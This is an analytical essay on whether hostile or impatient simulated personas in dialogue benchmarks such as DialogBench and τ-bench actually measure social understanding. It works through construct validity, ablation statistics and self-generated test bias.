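# Hostile Simulated Personas in Dialogue Tests and Whether They Measure Social Understanding

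## What an unfriendly simulated persona is and what a score on it could show

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, such as a chatbot or voice assistant. Most current ones run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how text continues. Testing a dialogue system requires conversations. Real ones are expensive to collect, and public ones may have been in the tested model's training data, so test builders often have a second language model write them. They give that model a persona, a description of a character to act out. An unfriendly persona makes the speaker rude, sarcastic, quarrelsome, impatient or offensive.

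A single word can be enough to specify an unfriendly persona. An example in *SDialog* (2025), a programming toolkit for simulated conversations, sets a customer's politeness to "rude", "neutral" or "high" and leaves a language model to fill in the name, age and urgency. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, grades customers by "adversarial intensity", from people who accept what the agent recommends to dissatisfied ones who want to negotiate. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes each user by five personality scores between 0 and 1; an agreeableness of 0.1 with a neuroticism of 0.9 gives a confrontational customer who reacts emotionally. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) ties hostility to events. Its impatient user may lose its temper when the agent reports a failure or takes too long. The odds rise with each failure or delay,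 and after the first outburst the user stays cynical to the end. These methods produce different kinds of hostile user. Unlike a customer who turns nasty after a third failed booking, one who is nasty from the first line may give the agent nothing to put right.

### One remark in two test formats

Suppose a shop has lost a kettle that a customer returned, and the shop's agent offers store credit. The customer, who wants the money back on the card, answers, "Lovely, more money to spend at the place that lost my kettle." Most adults would understand that the customer is annoyed and is refusing the credit.

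In a scripted dialogue, a language model writes both sides of this conversation in advance. The tested system reads the text and answers a four-option question, such as whether the customer wants to accept the credit, get a refund on the card, order a second kettle, or praise the shop. This task is called intent classification. The answer key here is the refund, and the score is the share of questions on which the system picks the key. *DialogBench* (Ou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses this format.

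The other format uses a user simulator, and the tested system is the shop's agent. A language model plays the customer from hidden instructions (the kettle is lost, you want a refund on your card, you are sarcastic and short-tempered) and makes the remark only if the conversation leads there. Nobody asks the agent what the remark meant. The agent may take "lovely" at face value, book the credit and fail. It may also recover from a misreading by asking whether the customer would prefer the card, and succeed despite getting a sharp answer. An agent that understands what the customer wants can still fail by sending the wrong command to the shop's software. The success rate does not distinguish between these cases.

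Much of the live testing builds on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks developed at the company Sierra. In the original version, GPT-4 plays the customer from instructions that the agent cannot see; one sample customer is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent looks up and changes orders or bookings under a written company policy. Each task has only one correct outcome. A program compares the final database with that outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer any figures they needed. Tact earns no credit, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass while breaking the policy, for instance by issuing a return that the customer never confirmed. In 2024, an agent running on GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks, and had only about a 25% chance of completing the same retail task in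 all of eight attempts. Scores have since risen a good deal, and the announcement of Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, a later extension, reports about 85% for text agents with reasoning.

### Why builders add unfriendly speakers

Developers train language models to be agreeable assistants, and the models stay agreeable when they play somebody else. Ou and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 wrote hardly any unfriendly dialogues by default. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes simulated users as "cooperative and homogeneous" for the same reason. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) attributes the problem to using assistant models to simulate users at all, and cites an earlier finding that "better assistants yield worse simulators". If that is right, giving a model an unfriendly persona doesn't remove its agreeableness, and some of it may still show in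 the dialogue.

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that real users were often confrontational when a service had failed them. Shim and colleagues took their categories of difficult behaviour from marketing research and from logs of real conversations with chatbots. A shop that has tested its agent only on patient customers does not know how the agent will handle difficult ones.

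Another reason to use unfriendly personas is that easy tests stop separating good systems from better ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which programs now reach about 99.87% accuracy and which researchers regard as solved. DialogBench was close to that point from the start on intent classification, where GPT-4 came within about two percentage points of human experts even with unfriendly speakers mixed in. Harder speakers can lower scores and spread the systems out again, but so can bad spelling or a badly worded question. A drop in scores is therefore no evidence that the test has come closer to measuring the intended ability.

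### Social understanding

Social understanding is the ability to infer what a person means, feels and wants from what they say and do in a particular situation. The definition includes the situation because words alone don't always show what someone means. For example, "Lovely" is probably sincere when it comes from a customer who has just received a refund. Psychologists use the broader term theory of mind for reasoning about other people's mental states. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) treat this reasoning as central to nearly all social life, including understanding non-literal language.

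Researchers disagree about whether correct behaviour is enough for a model to count as having theory of mind. In Hu and colleagues' notation, a person sees an action *A* and uses a mental computation *f* to attribute a mental state *M* to whoever performed it. A model sees the same action and uses *f′* to arrive at *M′*. On one standard, the model has theory of mind if *M′* = *M*, meaning it gives the answers people give. A stricter standard also requires *f′* = *f*, meaning it uses the same kind of computation. They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead shows self-recognition by touching the dot. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees red would pass the test, but nobody would conclude that it recognised itself.

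Much of the disagreement over language models is about whether matching behaviour is enough or the computation behind it also matters. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 did better than people on tests of irony, which someone who asks only for matching behaviour will stress. It also reports that models do not always cope with reworded versions of a classic puzzle about what one character thinks another believes, and someone who cares about the computation will stress that result instead.

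Anyone who settles for testing behaviour must still say which behaviour. *Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind benchmarks, separates literal theory of mind, roughly the ability to give correct answers about another agent, from functional theory of mind, the ability to act well with that agent. In its experiments, language models played simple games with very simple partners, and a model could be good at either kind and poor at the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the knowing–doing gap. In the kettle example, a system might pick the refund out of four options and still book the credit when acting as the shop's agent. A scripted dialogue would miss this because it can detect only failures of knowing.

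### Construct validity and how a test loses it

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate and assume to be reflected in test performance, such as anxiety. A test used only to predict sales can be checked against sales figures, but no single outside measure is enough to validate a test of anxiety, so researchers have to rely on a pattern of results. In the paper's example, scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. Ambition looks unlikely after further results, because X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Researchers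 who interpret a score on sarcastic dialogues also have to rule out other explanations, such as a habit of choosing the gloomiest option whenever the text contains an insult.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. For example, a τ-bench result could be a fair estimate of how many orders an agent gets right but a poor measure of how well it understands people.

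Work on language models has taken up these ideas only recently. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, wants researchers to write down how an ability should relate to simpler tasks and neighbouring abilities before designing the test. An advantage of this approach is that researchers don't first have to decide whether a model has theory of mind or only behaves as if it does.

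Messick named two ways a test can lose validity. One is by including too much, so that something unrelated to the ability being tested affects the scores. His example of such irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge so wordy that poor readers fail it. An unfriendly persona can cause the same problem. If the rude customer never gives the order number, the agent fails however well it has read the customer's mood. Shim and colleagues guarded against this by checking that each simulated user had conveyed everything the task required, and by rerunning the conversations in which it had not. A system can also score too high if a model always marks sarcasm with the same few stock phrases and the system learns them.

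A test can also leave out part of what it is meant to measure, which Messick called construct underrepresentation. Open insults are a small part of what makes people hard to read. Cold politeness, teasing between friends and justified anger all call for social understanding, and a persona whose instructions amount to "be rude" may produce none of them. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) also reports that real customers sometimes lose the will to continue, and that simulators fail to reproduce this when simulating those same customers. Making the persona ruder would not obviously fix that.

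Whether something is irrelevant to a score depends on the claim the score is meant to support. If a shop wants to know how many orders will go wrong with angry customers, a withheld order number is relevant as long as angry customers really do withhold it.

### From a score to a claim about understanding

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, treated the interpretation of a score as an argument made up of several inferences, and advised testers to gather evidence especially for its most doubtful parts. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this approach to machine learning. They write it as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, meaning that a measurement *M* supports an inference *I* only together with assumptions *A*, and bolder inferences need more assumptions. For unfriendly personas, the argument has four steps.

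| Step | Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system did well on these items | Checks of the answer key or the expected database state; repeated runs |
| 2 | It would do well on other simulated hostility | New personas, other degrees of hostility, other models playing the speaker |
| 3 | It would do well with hostile people | Records of real hostile talk; people and simulators given the same tasks |
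| 4 | It understands them | Agreement with other tests of social understanding; reworded items; the exclusion of rival explanations |

A score can be inaccurate even as a measure of performance on these particular items. Sierra has had to correct τ-bench tasks whose expected actions were wrong, and an agent that acted correctly on such a task would have lost the point.

Generalizing a score to other simulated hostility is mostly a sampling problem. The statistics are simple if the test items are a large random sample from a fixed population, but nobody has a list of all possible simulated insults to draw from. Testers can instead vary the persona and the model that plays it, then check whether the results hold. They may not, since *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* cites studies in which changing the simulator changed the ranking of the tested systems.

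Generalizing from a score to hostile people requires a different kind of evidence, which must come from human participants because more simulated quarrels would not supply it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) illustrates this approach by comparing human participants with simulators on the same τ-bench tasks. The simulator must also respond to the assistant as people do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) points out that a simulator can object as often as real users do without objecting more or less when the assistant's behaviour changes. Scores from such a simulator would not reflect an agent's ability to calm people down. Comparisons between a benchmark and a more realistic setting are uncommon in the wider field. Bean and colleagues found them in 31% of the articles they reviewed.

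An easy way to test the claim about understanding would be to present each sarcastic remark a second time, in a situation where the speaker means it sincerely. A system that interprets "lovely" as anger in both cases has learned to associate the word with anger without learning anything about the customer. Passing this test would still not satisfy people who think understanding requires a human-like computation.

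The number of these steps a builder needs depends on the test's purpose. A stress test needs only the first, because it is meant to find failures, not to estimate how common they are in use. If a sarcastic persona gets an agent to cancel the wrong flight, the developer has a fault to fix, whether or not any real passenger has ever talked that way. A measurement of social understanding needs all four steps. Builders sometimes mix the two purposes. Shim and colleagues offer their simulator as a way to "stress-test tool agents under realistic conditions", but the claim of realism needs a comparison with people to support it. Ou and colleagues expect unfriendly scenarios to reveal "the true level of LLMs as human-like dialogue systems", which is a claim about measurement. The distinction matters most when a system passes, because a pass may mean only that these particular rude customers did not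 trigger a fault.

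## DialogBench: the effect of adding unfriendly speakers to written test dialogues

DialogBench comes from Kuaishou, the Chinese company behind the video app Kwai. Ou and colleagues had GPT-4 write two versions of the test, one with a request for unfriendly speakers and one without, and then answer both. GPT-4 did better on the version written without the request. They took this as evidence that unfriendly speakers make conversations harder to handle.

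### How GPT-4 wrote and checked the items

DialogBench has 12 tasks. Some are about content, such as finding a date in a dialogue or choosing the best summary. Others are about what the speakers want, what they feel, and how they are related. Several involve choosing the line that should come next.

GPT-4 writes each item in a single response. For intent classification, the prompt specifies a two-person dialogue of at least ten turns on a set topic, such as shopping or medicine. GPT-4 then adds a question about a speaker's view, plan or next action, four options, an explanation and the letter of the correct option, so the answer key is based on GPT-4's own interpretation of the speaker. The question must depend on the whole dialogue, the wrong options must use information from it, and the correct option must not simply copy a line. Most other tasks work the same way, though a few have only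 two or three options.

GPT-4 also checked the finished items. In a separate prompt, Ou and colleagues gave it the dialogue, question, options and answer key and told it to answer "correct" or "incorrect" without any analysis. They discarded the items it rejected, 10.08% on average. Kwai's repository for the test lists 9,811 items, between 709 and 931 per task.

### The request for unfriendly speakers

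Ou and colleagues called GPT-4's habit of writing friendly dialogues a "style bias". To counter it, they added a paragraph to the prompts for all 12 tasks. It tells GPT-4 to give both speakers random personalities and, with "a certain probability", to make them unfriendly. The result should be "unfriendly, ironic, offensive, quarreling, specifying, weird, and negative content". ("Specifying" is probably a mistranslation, since one of the prompts has "sophistical" in the same place.)

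DialogBench justifies adding unfriendly speakers by saying that unfriendly talk is common among people. The prompt says that the added content "simulates the dialogue scenes of real human beings", but neither the prompt nor the paper's ethics statement cites any evidence about how people talk. The prompt also doesn't specify how often speakers should be unfriendly.

GPT-4 may not have followed the paragraph closely. The intent prompt requires at least ten turns, but the repository lists an average of 7.72 for that task, and no task averages ten. Somebody would have to read the dialogues to find out how many are hostile. Removing the paragraph also changes more than the level of hostility, because a weird speaker isn't necessarily rude, and a speaker with a random personality may be neither.

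### What happened when the request was removed

Ou and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributed. They removed the style paragraph and had GPT-4 answer the resulting items. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, on the Chinese version of the test. The last column is calculated from the item counts in the repository, as explained below.

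| Task | With request | Without request | Change | Standard error of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn response generation (choosing the next line) | 77.75 | 91.03 | +13.28 | 1.8 |
| Emotion detection | 61.90 | 73.43 | +11.53 | 2.3 |
| Dialogue infilling (choosing a missing line) | 79.22 | 89.39 | +10.17 | 1.8 |
| Reply using background knowledge | 85.18 | 89.95 | +4.77 | 1.7 |
| Offensive detection | 83.15 | 84.55 | +1.40 | 1.8 |
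| Relation classification | 88.12 | 89.22 | +1.10 | 1.5 |
| Summarization | 90.22 | 91.32 | +1.10 | 1.5 |
| Reply fitting a personality | 72.83 | 73.51 | +0.68 | 2.2 |
| Slot filling (finding a detail) | 93.75 | 94.26 | +0.51 | 1.1 |
| Reply using common sense | 81.46 | 81.80 | +0.34 | 2.1 |
| Intent classification | 89.53 | 89.79 | +0.26 | 1.4 |
| Natural language inference (whether one statement follows from another) | 75.39 | 75.42 | +0.03 | 2.1 |
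| Overall | 81.54 | 85.31 | +3.77 | 0.5 |

The overall score rose by almost four points, and the four tasks at the top of the table account for about 88% of that gain. The score for intent classification, the task closest to testing understanding of what a person wants, hardly changed.

A change this small could easily come from the particular items GPT-4 happened to write. The standard error of a difference says roughly how far it would vary by chance if GPT-4 wrote fresh items each time. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies and each version has *n* items, it is

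√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*].

For intent classification, *p*₁ is 0.8953, *p*₂ is 0.8979 and *n* is 931, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The measured change of 0.26 points is less than a fifth of that, so it is not distinguishable from zero. For response generation, with 800 items, the standard error is about 1.8 points and the change is more than seven times as large, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

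The calculation assumes that both versions had the same number of items and that the repository's counts, which do not separate Chinese from English, are about right for the Chinese items. Somewhat different counts would hardly change the result. The formula also treats every item as independent, which is a bigger concern. If GPT-4 tends to repeat itself, the true uncertainty is larger, and the 4.77-point gain on replies using background knowledge looks less secure than the three gains above it.

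The changes on the other eight tasks, including intent classification, are all smaller than their standard errors. All eight are positive, which is weak evidence of a small general effect, but their average is about 0.7 points with a standard error of 0.6.

These results do not rule out an effect of hostility on intent classification. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −2.5 to +3.0 points, and the test mixes friendly and unfriendly dialogues in unknown proportions. If a fifth of the dialogues were unfriendly, a true overall effect of 3 points would mean that GPT-4 did 15 points worse on those. The data are consistent with an effect of that size and with no effect.

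Another, less flattering explanation for the steady intent score is that a dialogue of seven or eight turns usually gives several clues to what a speaker wants. The customer with the lost kettle may make a sarcastic remark about store credit and, two turns later, demand the money back on the card, so a system could misread the sarcasm completely and still choose the refund.

### Harder speakers or worse questions

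Ou and colleagues concluded that unfriendly communication "would greatly increase the difficulty of interaction". But the dialogues were scripted, so GPT-4 did not interact with anyone. It might have scored lower because hostile speakers are harder to understand, or because hostile dialogues led to worse questions and less certain answer keys. In the second case, the drop would reflect difficulty unrelated to what the test is meant to measure.

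This matters most for response generation, because its score changed most. Its prompt asks for four candidate replies that all suit the second speaker's personality and differ only in how coherently they continue the conversation. An abrupt change of subject is easy to reject when the speaker is polite, but a quarrelsome or weird speaker might well change the subject. For example, an angry customer who has been asked for an order number might reply that the shop's website is ugly too. The answer key may list that reply as incoherent, even though some angry customers would say it. The score for dialogue infilling, which also depends on choosing the line that fits best, fell almost as much.

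Emotion detection has a similar problem, because the correct answer is one of eight emotions, including anger, disgust and disappointment, and a quarrel can easily express all three. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) asked crowdworkers to name the emotion in maths problems that a language model had rewritten in an emotional tone. The workers were right 86.9% of the time overall but only 55% for anger, which they often confused with disgust. The texts were not quarrels, but the result suggests that anger is a poor answer key when disgust is also an option.

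The offensive-detection prompt nearly contradicts itself: it first specifies whether the dialogue should contain offensive remarks, then calls for offensive content with a certain probability regardless. Removing the style paragraph raised the score by only 1.4 points, although the conflict would be expected to produce wrong answer keys. The filter may have already caught the contradictory items. In a separate ablation without the filter, offensive detection fell from 83.15% to 70.88%, the largest drop on any task.

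A third possible explanation is the way the test presents the dialogues. Ou and colleagues gave them to chat models as if they were the model's own conversation with a user, with the first speaker's lines as the user's and the second speaker's as the model's. If the second speaker was rude, the conversation therefore showed GPT-4 being rude, and in response generation it had to choose its own next line. A model trained to be polite may then choose the most polite reply over the most coherent one, which would lower its score even if it understood the dialogue. This cannot fully explain the drop, because the model is in the same position when it has to choose a reply that fits a given personality, and its score on that task hardly changed.

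### Evidence from tests that change only the tone

DialogBench compares two different sets of dialogues, so it cannot separate these explanations. A matched design can separate them better because it keeps the question and answer key fixed and changes only the tone.

Dokme and colleagues took 900 problems from three existing tests, two of arithmetic and one of school science, and trained a language model to rewrite each in six emotions while keeping every number and relationship. In one example, a student complains about a teacher and swears while asking what mark is needed to pass. They used automatic checks, a second model and human reviewers to remove rewrites that had changed the problem. Across 18 models, the emotional versions lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points. Rewording without emotion caused no such drop, and translating the emotional versions back into neutral language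 recovered most of the loss. Tone alone can therefore make a question harder for a language model, as Ou and colleagues supposed.

The same experiment also supports the rival explanation. As Dokme and colleagues pushed the rewriting model towards stronger emotion, more of its rewrites failed to preserve the underlying problem. At the most extreme setting, human checkers found that only 38% of a small sample still posed the same problem. DialogBench asks for offence and quarrelling in every prompt and has no matching neutral version for checking whether the question stayed the same.

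The effect of tone also depends on the model. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) tested language models on 570 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, in seven tones ranging from sycophantic to threatening. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score varied by only 1.3 points, and was highest with threats and lowest with neutral wording. ChatGPT-5-nano scored 82.37% with neutral wording and 71.25% with threats. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did worst with sycophantic wording. DialogBench's ablation used only GPT-4, and these results give little reason to expect another model's score to drop by the same amount, or at all.

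Sarcasm in background text seems to matter less than errors in it. In *Emotional RAG LLMs*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024) gave four models factual questions and passages that might contain the answer. Making the passages sarcastic without changing their facts changed the models' accuracy by at most two points. When some of the sarcastic passages also contained false facts, accuracy was between 2.5 and 5.9 points lower than with the original passages. *Reading with Intent* (2025), which uses the same kind of material, reports that models handled sarcastic text better once its tone had been neutralised. In the 2024 experiments, however, neutralising factually correct sarcastic passages with a specially trained model helped both Llama 2 models but slightly hurt both Mistral models. It also helped the smaller Llama 2 model with passages that had never been sarcastic, so not all of the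 benefit came from removing sarcasm.

These experiments cannot settle how to interpret the DialogBench result, because none of their questions are about the speaker. A student who swears, for example, should get the same mark as a polite one. Questions about a dialogue are often partly about tone, and a neutral rewrite of "Lovely, more money to spend at the place that lost my kettle" would remove the sarcasm that the model has to understand. A matched test of dialogue could have a customer express the same wish plainly in one version and sarcastically in the other. Human readers would have to confirm that the wish is the same in both.

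### What the human scores can and cannot settle

Three experts answered 50 items from each task and averaged 93.33% on the Chinese version. They scored 96% on intent classification, compared with 89.53% for GPT-4. (The gap of about two points mentioned earlier is for the English version.) They scored 94% on both emotion detection and response generation, compared with 61.90% and 77.75% for GPT-4.

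These scores make it unlikely that broken questions caused the entire drop. Suppose they did on response generation, and that GPT-4 and the experts could only guess on the broken questions, with a one-in-four chance of matching the key. About a fifth of the questions would have to be broken to lower GPT-4's score from 91% to 78%. Experts who made no mistakes on the rest would then average about 85%, and would get 47 or more out of 50 right only about one time in twenty. But if broken questions caused half of the drop, the experts would do that well about half the time. It is therefore quite possible that broken questions caused a substantial part of the drop.

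The experts' scores don't narrow this down further because they are not split by style. If a fifth of the dialogues were unfriendly, each set of 50 would contain only about ten, and the experts could have missed three of those while getting everything else right. It would be useful to have experts answer a few hundred friendly and unfriendly items. If they did equally well on both while GPT-4 did worse on the unfriendly ones, that would be good evidence for Ou and colleagues' explanation. If the experts also did worse on the unfriendly items, or disagreed with one another, problems with the questions would be the more likely cause. The items could be sorted by style because the prompt has GPT-4 record each speaker's personality along with the item.

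On emotion detection, GPT-4 scored 32 points below the experts. When Ou and colleagues no longer asked for unfriendly speakers, its score rose by less than 12 points, so most of the gap had some other cause.

Several models without chat training did better than GPT-4 on this task, including the small InternLM-7B, which scored 69.93%. Ou and colleagues suspect that training models as assistants makes them worse at perceiving emotions. Their scoring method may also have contributed. They asked chat models to name an option, but for the other models they calculated which option had the highest probability. This could help a model that favours common answers if some answers are correct more often than others, for instance because quarrels make "anger" a frequent answer.

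### GPT-4 as writer, filter and test-taker

GPT-4 generated the dialogues and answer keys, filtered the items, and then got the highest overall score of the 26 models, 81.54% on the Chinese version. ChatGPT came second with 70.42%, and the best openly available model, Baichuan2-13B-Chat, scored 66.44%.

Later research found that models tend to do too well on tests they have written. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had seven models generate tests of mathematics and language understanding, and compared the results with those on tests written by people. It measured each model's accuracy relative to the average of a group of reference models. On its own test, a model's relative score was too high by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The largest cause was wrong answer keys, which accounted for about 67% of the effect in mathematics and 80% in language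 understanding. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key is likely to make the same mistake when taking the test, and its wrong answer is then marked correct.

This mechanism could hide a failure to understand hostile speakers. GPT-4 might write a sarcastic refusal that readers would recognise, but treat it as an acceptance when it later writes the answer key. If it misreads the line the same way during the test, it gets the point, and a system that understood the sarcasm loses it. The steady intent score might contain errors of this kind. Emotion detection is less of a concern because GPT-4 chose the emotion before writing the dialogue, and later failed to identify that emotion 38% of the time.

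The filter adds to the circularity. Overall accuracy without it was 77.27%, about four points lower, which Ou and colleagues took to mean that the rejected items were incorrect. If the filter removed about a tenth of the items, GPT-4's answers must have matched the key on roughly 39% of the rejected items, compared with 82% of the items it kept. Wrong keys could explain such a low figure, but so could correct but difficult items, since a model that misreads a dialogue will tend to judge a correct key wrong. The filter may therefore have removed some of the hostile remarks that GPT-4 understood least. This probably did not happen much in intent classification, where the score without the filter was only 0.31 points lower.

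Wrong answer keys can also change which system looks best. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites earlier work showing that tests with many errors can lead people to choose the weaker model. For DialogBench, this risk mostly affects models with similar scores. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write and mark a translation test, and each ranked itself first. But they also found that a leading model can still reliably test openly available models if the difference in quality is large. GPT-4's 15-point lead over Baichuan2-13B-Chat is therefore probably real, though its exact size may be wrong.

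The ablation is less reliable than the ranking because it depends on a difference of a few points in GPT-4's score, which the circularity distorts more than any other model's. The bias would cancel out if it were the same size in both versions, but nobody knows whether GPT-4 has the same advantage on friendly and unfriendly dialogues. Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias by having several models reword one another's questions and help correct one another's answer keys, which raised the average correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833. Giving both versions of DialogBench to models other than GPT-4 would have been a simpler first check.

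### The scores as history

These experiments used the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Even the small models in *Mind Your Tone* are much more recent, and DialogBench scores for current models are hard to find. Kwai's repository includes the items, the prompts and a script for running the test, but gives results for only 28 models from the same period as GPT-4. The ablation therefore shows only how one early model performed on dialogues with unfriendly characters it had written itself. Newer models might show a smaller drop or none, and even GPT-4 showed no clear drop on intent classification.

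Some newer tests rely on people rather than a model to label what the speaker felt. In *AttuneBench* (2026), people talk with a language model and label each turn themselves, and other models must then match those labels. Because the labels come from someone who was in the conversation, the writer and the test-taker are much less likely to share an error.

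## Experiments with live simulated users who turn impatient or abusive

Unlike the written speakers in DialogBench, a live simulated user can be made angry by the system being tested. Shim and colleagues at Seoul National University built such a simulator and ran five agents against it. Impatience lowered most of the agents' scores, though less than small talk did. The errors suggest that the agents failed mostly by not finishing the task, and seldom by misunderstanding what the user wanted.

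### How the simulated user loses its temper

GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user from hidden instructions, as in τ-bench. Shim and colleagues first split the instructions into separate facts, such as the day of travel and the number of passengers. Another language model call tracks which facts the user has mentioned. If the simulator tries to end the conversation before mentioning them all, a further prompt adds the missing facts to its message. A separate check stops the user from telling the agent to go ahead with a booking and then leaving before the agent has made it.

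A separate set of prompts produces the anger, which can be triggered by a reply in which the agent reports a failure or by delay, defined as the user having supplied every fact and still not having what it asked for. A trigger does not always cause an outburst, but each one raises the chance that the next will. For each outburst, the program randomly chooses abuse, a threat (of legal action, a boycott or a public complaint), or urging the agent to hurry up. The prompt specifies how angry the user is and includes an instruction to write a frustrated message "regardless of the context of this conversation". After the first outburst, the program uses another prompt to rewrite the user's ordinary messages in a dry, sarcastic tone, without swearing or changing the facts.

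This design separates hostility from content almost completely. The outbursts need not contain anything about the booking, and the sarcastic messages keep all their information. An agent could therefore ignore the anger and still complete the task. In the kettle example, by contrast, the customer refuses the store credit only through sarcasm, so an agent that ignored the tone would get the answer wrong.

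In one published conversation, the user asks for a cheap Welsh restaurant in the centre of Cambridge. The agent understands the request from the start, but finds no match and offers to widen the search. The user complains, asks for a cheap Chinese restaurant instead and gets three names. Without choosing one, it brings up the lack of a Welsh restaurant again, threatens to sue and complains that everything is taking too long. After several outbursts and apologies, it picks one of the three and the agent books a table.

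### Success rates with and without impatience

Shim and colleagues used 89 scenarios from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about visiting Cambridge, and 157 tasks from τ-bench. Each MultiWOZ scenario calls for several bookings, such as a restaurant and a train. Every agent attempted every task four times with each kind of user, and a program checked the final state of the database. The ordinary user has the same tracker but never gets angry. The table shows success rates in percent.

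| Agent | MultiWOZ, ordinary | MultiWOZ, impatient | Change | τ-bench, ordinary | τ-bench, impatient | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 | 90.7 | −2.0 | 45.5 | 45.1 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 | 26.7 | +3.1 | 12.0 | 8.8 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-235b | 77.8 | 69.4 | −8.4 | 41.4 | 37.6 | −3.8 |
| Qwen3-30b | 48.3 | 41.0 | −7.3 | 27.9 | 24.8 | −3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 62.6 | 47.5 | −15.1 | 21.8 | 17.8 | −4.0 |

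Chance could explain some of these changes but not all. If every run counts as independent, the standard errors of the MultiWOZ changes are between two and four points. Llama's drop is about four times its standard error, and the larger Qwen model's is about two and a half times. No single τ-bench drop is more than twice its standard error, but all five scores fell, and the average drop of 2.9 points has a standard error of only about 1.1.

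GPT-4.1-nano's improvement on MultiWOZ is about one standard error, and it disappeared in further tests. When Shim and colleagues allowed longer conversations, the same agent scored 22.5% with the ordinary user and 19.4% with the impatient one. When they added 143 simpler scenarios, it scored 39.1% and 37.1%.

The simulator can also play three other kinds of difficult user, and on average each lowered success more than the impatient user did. Across the five agents and both tests, a user who kept wandering off the subject lowered success by an average of 29.1% relative to each agent's score with the ordinary user. The average drop was 17.7% for a user who sends clipped or unfinished messages, 12.3% for one who asks for services the agent cannot provide, and 10.6% for the impatient user.

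The off-topic user complains when the agent ignores its remarks, so it is not always friendly. Some of these complaints are unjustified. In one conversation, the user asks for a hotel and for the highest score in golf history. The agent finds the hotel and replies that it has no access to golf records, but the user complains that its question "went completely unanswered". Unjustified complaints like this take up turns, so these simulator errors may account for part of the 29.1%.

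How a builder implements a trait also affects the size of the drop. GPT-4.1-mini's success on MultiWOZ fell from 92.7% to 82.9% when the user was both impatient and off-topic. When Shim and colleagues used a simpler simulator, with the same traits described in its prompt but none of the extra modules, success fell only from 93.5% to 90.2%. Anyone testing with only the simpler version would have concluded that the agent copes well with such users.

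### Misreading the user or failing to finish

Shim and colleagues blame the losses largely on apologies. Every agent apologised more to impatient users in both tests. On MultiWOZ, the share of Llama's messages that contained an apology rose from 16% to 35%. Agents had 30 steps per conversation, counting messages and commands, and failed any task they hadn't solved by then. An apology uses up a step, delays the booking and may provoke another outburst.

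Some of the data fit this explanation. The share of Llama's MultiWOZ conversations that ran out of steps rose from 22% to 35%, nearly as much as its success rate fell. But when Shim and colleagues raised the limit to 50 steps, the smaller Qwen model scored 47.8% with ordinary users and 41.0% with impatient ones, almost the same gap as before. If apologies had merely slowed the model down, the extra steps should have narrowed the gap. The model may have been repeating itself without making progress, in which case running out of steps was a symptom of the problem and not its cause. The rerun did not include Llama, whose success rate fell the most, so the explanation may still hold for that agent.

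How often an agent apologises is also a poor guide to how much its score falls. GPT-4.1-nano apologised more than any other agent on MultiWOZ, in 36% of its messages to the impatient user, and its score did not fall. The larger Qwen model apologised least, in 12% of its messages, and its score fell by more than eight points.

The types of error are better evidence of whether the agents misunderstood users. In the published MultiWOZ error counts, summed across all five agents, failures to book anything rose from 806 to 981 with impatient users, while wrong bookings fell from 248 to 220. If the agents had misread angry users, wrong bookings would be expected to rise. The τ-bench errors changed in a similar way. Cases in which the agent left out a required action rose from 1,498 to 1,564, and cases in which it carried one out with the wrong details fell from 774 to 717.

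These counts suggest poor conversation management rather than misunderstanding, but they don't settle the question. An agent that makes fewer bookings has fewer chances to get one wrong, so the decline in wrong bookings may not be an improvement. Some of the missing bookings could also have begun with a misunderstanding, for example if the agent took an outburst to mean that the user no longer wanted the table and waited for new instructions. Finding out how often that happened would require reading the failed conversations.

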